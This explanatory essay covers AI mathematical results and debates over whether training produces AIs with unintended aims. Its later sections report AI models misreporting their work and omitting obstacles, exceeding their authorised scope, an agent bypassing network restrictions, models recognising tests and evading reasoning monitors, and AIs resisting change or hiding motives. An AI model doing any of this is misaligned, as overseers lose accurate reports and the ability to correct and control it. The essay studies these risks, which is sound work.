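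A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture. The model's disproof was 18 pages long, and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

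One of the two problems that GPT-6 Astra solved concerns how many primes divide at least one of the sums of pairs from a set of n different whole numbers. For 1, 2 and 4, the sums are 3, 5 and 6, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. In 1934, Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the count grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked whether it always grows faster. The strongest of GPT-6 Astra's proofs shows that it grows at least as fast as the square root of n. For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, that raises the guaranteed count from about 14 to 1,000.

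Adamczewski and Bloom gave the model more attempts, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. It solved this problem four times out of four, and the other one six times out of six. On a first look, they think each set of solutions contains three distinct arguments. So after a few attempts, a researcher could not have predicted which argument the next one would use. They could have predicted with some confidence that it would succeed, but that didn't make the first proof any less new.

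The extra attempts brought the total solved to 5 of the 68 problems, at a cost of more than $220,000. By 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved a combined 17, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs from OpenAI.

No one had found these solutions before, but Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a new solution doesn't always contain a significant new idea. A famous problem may need only a small change to a known method that everyone had missed, and experts may need a long time to tell whether a solution is more than that. It was possible to state every proof beforehand. A Lean proof is a finite string of characters, so a program that tried every string in order of length would eventually reach it, although not within the lifetime of the universe. People also chose the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom note that finding the right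 question is often the harder part of research, and a proof checker can't assess whether a question is a good one.

In November 2026, AI helped to produce a proof that was new in history, though mathematicians had expected its conclusion for decades. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof's 17 million lines through several Lean checkers and found every step valid. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a statement in which Alpöge says that he set the direction, which was to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the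 end.

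## What human aims show about the aims of trained AI

An AI system can find a new proof without sharing its developers' aims. Having an aim here means continuing to steer towards a result when circumstances change, as a wolf does when the deer it is chasing turns. People who worry about the aims of future AI often point to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet hardly anyone today tries to leave as many as possible.

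Yudkowsky made this argument in an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, where he asked why evolution had produced brains that would invent condoms. He and Soares gave it a chapter in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes it as a cautionary tale for anyone who thinks selecting AIs for friendly answers will produce friendly AIs.

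### From contraception to AI

The argument has seven steps:

1. Natural selection favoured genes that raised reproductive fitness.
2. Those genes gave people desires for other things, such as sex, sweet food and friendship. These were proxies for fitness, meaning that people who pursued them in ancestral conditions tended to leave more descendants.
3. People later invented contraception and junk food, which satisfy the desires without the old effect on fitness.
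4. Most people went on pursuing the proxies.
5. So a search that favours one thing can produce a mind that wants another.
6. AI training is also a search, and it favours whatever earns a good score.
7. So training an AI on an objective need not produce an AI that wants that objective.

Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sugary and fatty food once led people to eat healthily, but that a small difference between what they pursued and what was good for them grew large when technology improved. He expects the same to happen with AIs that are helpful today.

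People draw conclusions of different strengths from the human case. The weakest is that an AI's aims can differ from its training objective, which one clear example is enough to show. To show that this is likely, we also need evidence that AI training resembles the human case in the relevant ways. To show that it is nearly certain to end badly, we need reasons to think that developers won't notice the difference in time or won't be able to correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares hold this last view, but they don't base it on evolution alone. They also argue that some problems will appear only after an AI has reflected on its aims or built other AIs.

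### Whether people still want what selection favoured

Evolution has no goal, so people can't have betrayed one. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this objection and also shows how to avoid it. We can treat fitness as the counterpart of a loss and say that selection favoured it but people don't pursue it. None of the seven steps requires more than that. The objection does matter when people call contraception a failure of evolution, because nobody intended a different result, whereas an AI with the wrong aims would differ from what its developers intended.

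*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* draws the opposite lesson from the human case. It argues that selection favoured particular traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favoured each one. People still have those traits, so if the comparison holds, this makes it more likely that AIs will do what training selected them to do. That would reassure developers only if training selected for exactly what they wanted. If confident answers score well, for example, training can select for sounding confident, whether or not developers wanted that.

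A more familiar objection is that many people want children. In *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people compete much harder for promotions than for chances to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors. They also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery and prevents every illness. They think most parents would eventually want it for their children if it proved safe, which would show that people care about their children and not about their genes.

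This thought experiment is less convincing than it looks, because selection favours heritable traits, whatever carries them, rather than DNA as such. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that animals could carry extra copies of their genome in every cell with little disadvantage, but generally don't. If the new machinery passed on the parents' traits, the parents would lose little fitness. Adoption is a better example, because parents can love an adopted child who is no more closely related to them than a stranger.

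The same post argues that people are at least partly aligned with fitness. It says most people want a future full of people like themselves, and that their apparently misdirected desires led to industry and a population explosion. But population growth is the wrong measure, because selection depends on how well variants do relative to one another. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* defends the comparison but concedes a better version of the objection, which is that if a small change in human psychology would have greatly increased fitness, selection should already have produced it. That is plausible for ancestral conditions, but modern contraception is too recent for selection to have adapted people to it.

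Selection may still narrow the gap between human desires and reproduction. Suppose one person in ten inherits a strong wish for a large family and has three children on average, while everyone else has 1.5, and children always share their parents' wish. The ratio between the groups then doubles each generation, from 1:9 to 16:9 after four generations, when 64 per cent of people have the wish. Real desires are much less heritable, so the change would be slower. Contraception is evidence that a search can lag behind a sudden change in conditions, but the gap may be temporary. Developers can respond much faster than selection, provided they notice the problem and still control the model.

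The book's example of sucralose, a sweetener with practically no calories, is a weaker example than contraception. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects that too much sugar harms health and fertility where food is plentiful, so sucralose brings people closer to what selection favoured. It may still have been hard to predict that people would come to like sucralose, but that doesn't make the taste harmful.

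People value their descendants somewhat, but they also pursue many other things. Some optimists hope that AIs will likewise care somewhat about humans. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI might then keep a few people on a reserve and use almost everything else for its own purposes. They expect such an AI to pursue, in place of friendliness, "a pointless shadow of what any human would wish or intend". Whether the human case supports this conclusion depends on how closely AI resembles it, which we can't determine by studying humans alone.

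### How much the human case can show

One example is weak evidence of how often something happens. Suppose searches of this kind produce minds with unintended aims either 95 per cent of the time or half the time, and you think the two rates are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, finding one such mind raises the probability of the higher rate from 50 to about 66 per cent. All humans count as one example because they share one evolutionary history. Frogs that snap at pellets as well as flies may be another example, but they also come from natural selection, so they are poor evidence about training.

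*The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the stronger objection that comparing AI with evolution may have been reasonable in 2005, but that researchers can now train models and observe how they behave on unfamiliar inputs. It compares this to forecasting war casualties. Most wars have fewer than a million casualties, and that is a reasonable starting point for a forecast about the next war. But it would be absurd to use it to estimate casualties in the war in Ukraine, because there is direct evidence about that war.

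This is right about today's models. The experiments on emergent misalignment are much better evidence of how fine-tuning changes a model than people's use of condoms is. But the most pessimistic predictions concern future AIs with far more power to change their surroundings, which we can't yet observe. Experiments on existing models are still the best starting point for predicting how those AIs will behave, but broad comparisons are more useful here than the post allows.

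Selection also faced an obstacle that developers don't. *Thou Art Godshatter* notes that before the twentieth century nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness, which counts relatives' reproduction as well as one's own. Genes could hardly have built a brain that reliably wanted something so abstract. Language models train on a vast amount of text about what people want, so their developers can at least refer to the right aim, although a model can understand an aim without having it.

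Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human evolution is no evidence for AI misalignment. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly improve and its good behaviour fails to keep up. People who expect one often cite the rapid rise of human civilisation, which Pope attributes to culture. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection takes one step. Before culture, nearly all that learning died with the animal. Even if people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

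Developers don't train AI in this way. Pope argues that they would get a similar leap for the same reasons only if they created an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, gave it about a billion times as much computation as the outer search, and let it run unsupervised. He compares evolution to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps, and says other carmakers can learn practically nothing from the fact that its cars sometimes explode.

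Pope's explanation fits contraception well, since culture produced it much faster than selection could respond, and it is a good reason not to expect AI to repeat human history. But it doesn't show that only evolution produces proxies, because a model can also learn to pursue something that merely correlated with a high score. Pope thought that AI abilities could still grow very quickly if AIs contributed to AI research, though less abruptly than human abilities did and with more opportunity for experiments. That possibility is closer now. According to the blogger Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI judged in November 2026 that its new model GPT-6.2 Astra met the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the first of its released models to do so.

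### The same point without evolution

Many defenders of the comparison with evolution say it only illustrates the general point that success in training doesn't determine how a system will behave in new conditions. A comment on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues, without mentioning evolution, that a low loss doesn't show how a model achieves it, and so doesn't allow strong predictions about the model's behaviour outside training.

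A model with two parameters, a and b, is enough to demonstrate this. Suppose it rates answers by the formula ax + bz, where x is 1 if the answer is accurate and 0 if it isn't, and z is 1 if the answer sounds confident and 0 if it doesn't. The developers want the model to rate accurate answers 3 and inaccurate ones 0, however they sound. In the training examples, every accurate answer sounds confident and no inaccurate one does, so the loss is zero whenever a + b = 3.

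Fodor's problem of traits that occur together arises here because x and z are always equal in training, so gradient descent changes a and b by the same amount at each step. If a starts at 1 and b at 0, they end at 2 and 1, and if they start the other way round, they end at 1 and 2. Both models have a perfect training score. But the first gives a rating of 1 to a false answer that sounds confident, and the second gives it a 2, when the correct rating is 0.

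The developers can solve it by adding one more training example, an accurate answer that sounds hesitant. That answer should get a rating of 3, so a must be 3 and b must be 0. But to know to include this example, the developers must first realise that an answer can be accurate without sounding confident. In a real model, nobody can list all the features that happened to occur together in training.

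This example shows, without relying on humans or evolution, that a gap can open, and even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that much. It doesn't show how common or harmful such gaps will be. It also concerns behaviour in general rather than aims specifically, and a model can behave badly in new conditions without pursuing any aim.

People who accept the general point can still learn from biology, but they have to be specific. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise care with biological analogies. They reject the idea of training AIs in simulated hunter-gatherer tribes to make them kind, partly because most other animals also evolved and didn't turn out like humans. Lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs.

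### Breeding as a closer comparison

AI developers are more like breeders than like natural selection. Breeders have aims, choose which animals reproduce, and control much of the environment in which the offspring grow up. They can inspect the offspring, reject those they don't want, and try again. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that people have bred many kinds of dog for meekness, low aggression and obedience. Dogs that attack people are often killed or kept from breeding.

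The relevant test of a spaniel is whether it behaves as its breeders wanted, not whether it tries to have as many puppies as possible. Spaniels usually do behave as intended, so domestic animals are a fairly encouraging precedent for AI. Developers also have finer control than breeders, since they don't have to wait for a useful mutation.

Breeders still get results they didn't choose. Fodor's grandmother got elaborate roots, and Boudry and Friederich mention domesticated crops, including potatoes, that became poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated. A breeder can discard such a crop, but only after someone discovers that it is poisonous.

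Humans also gained the power to redesign their world, which dogs never did, and used it to get sweetness and sex without the usual consequences. If future AIs gain many new ways to get what they pursue, the human case may be a better guide than dog breeding to what happens next. Developers would struggle to test for this in advance, because they can't safely give an AI real power as an experiment, and it may recognise a simulation. An AI may also work out what its developers are looking for and behave accordingly, which a dog can do only a little.

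### Whether selection would make AI selfish

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems will literally undergo natural selection. AIs differ, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones, so AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions. Hendrycks expected competition between companies and countries to favour selfish AIs that seek power, as selection often favours selfish animals.

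Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so a breeder's dogs meet them too. Blind selection tends to favour selfishness because animals that protect themselves and gather resources usually leave more offspring. An AI's success depends instead on what developers, customers and regulators want. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by this definition today's AIs are domesticated. They add that a domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since an army could select AIs for being lethal.

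Competition could still produce AIs that nobody wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries, helped by regulation and, in aviation, by passengers who cared about safety. They concede that AI has a much wider range of uses and that its developers understand it less well. Another difference is that plane crashes become public, while a customer may never learn that an AI left a problem out of its report. If such reports please customers more, the market can reward the omission without anyone intending it.

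A selfish AI might also hide its motives from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the deception can't explain how it became selfish. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, but it leaves out a different danger. An AI with almost any lasting aim could have a reason to resist being changed, because it might then stop pursuing that aim. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this argument, known as instrumental convergence, but leave it outside the scope of their paper.

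They do agree with Hendrycks about one scenario. If AIs copied themselves without human supervision and competed for money and computing power, they would be like domestic animals that had gone feral, and blind selection could begin to favour selfishness. Escaping from a test wouldn't be enough to make AIs feral in this sense, because a feral population also has to reproduce.

### What developers can do that selection can't

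Unlike natural selection, AI developers can forecast their results, test them before release, change their objective or stop. They can also take responsibility for the outcome. OpenAI used several of these powers with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026.

In late September, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

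The model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, a fault that OpenAI calls "model laziness". According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was hard to get a model to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. This may be because persistence and overstepping often earned the same score in training, like accuracy and confidence in the two-parameter model. But this is only a guess, because OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause.

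OpenAI also stopped a training run that month after an agent based on a different model got around network restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI ended the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training of its most capable models. When it resumed, it cut off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Nobody could have restrained humans in this way while finding out what they would do with contraception.

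Developers can also try to predict misbehaviour and fix it before users encounter it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, the company's programming tool.

How much testing helps depends on how many faulty models it catches. Suppose one candidate model in five has a hidden fault, and tests catch 90 per cent of the faulty models and never reject a good one. About 2.4 per cent of the models that pass will then be faulty. If the tests catch only half of the faulty models, the figure is about 11 per cent. Tests can also become less effective over time. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, and developers who adjust a model until it passes may train it only to pass.

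OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November 2026. According to its system card, which Zvi quotes, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Zvi thinks tests become more misleading over time, and concludes from the similar scores that OpenAI is losing ground. The scores alone don't show that, but they are weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model recognises tests more often.

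OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. OpenAI therefore isolates models, monitors them, and requires a safety review before each new stage. These precautions are sensible because they can limit harm even when developers are wrong about a model's aims. But they don't give the model the right aims, and they work only if the model doesn't find a way around them.

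Foresight also brings responsibility. Nobody is to blame for the human taste for sugar, but when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it knew that the model omitted obstacles more often. It published the finding and said it was investigating the cause, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). If an omission harms a customer, OpenAI can't claim to be surprised, though it may be able to say that it didn't intend the omission.
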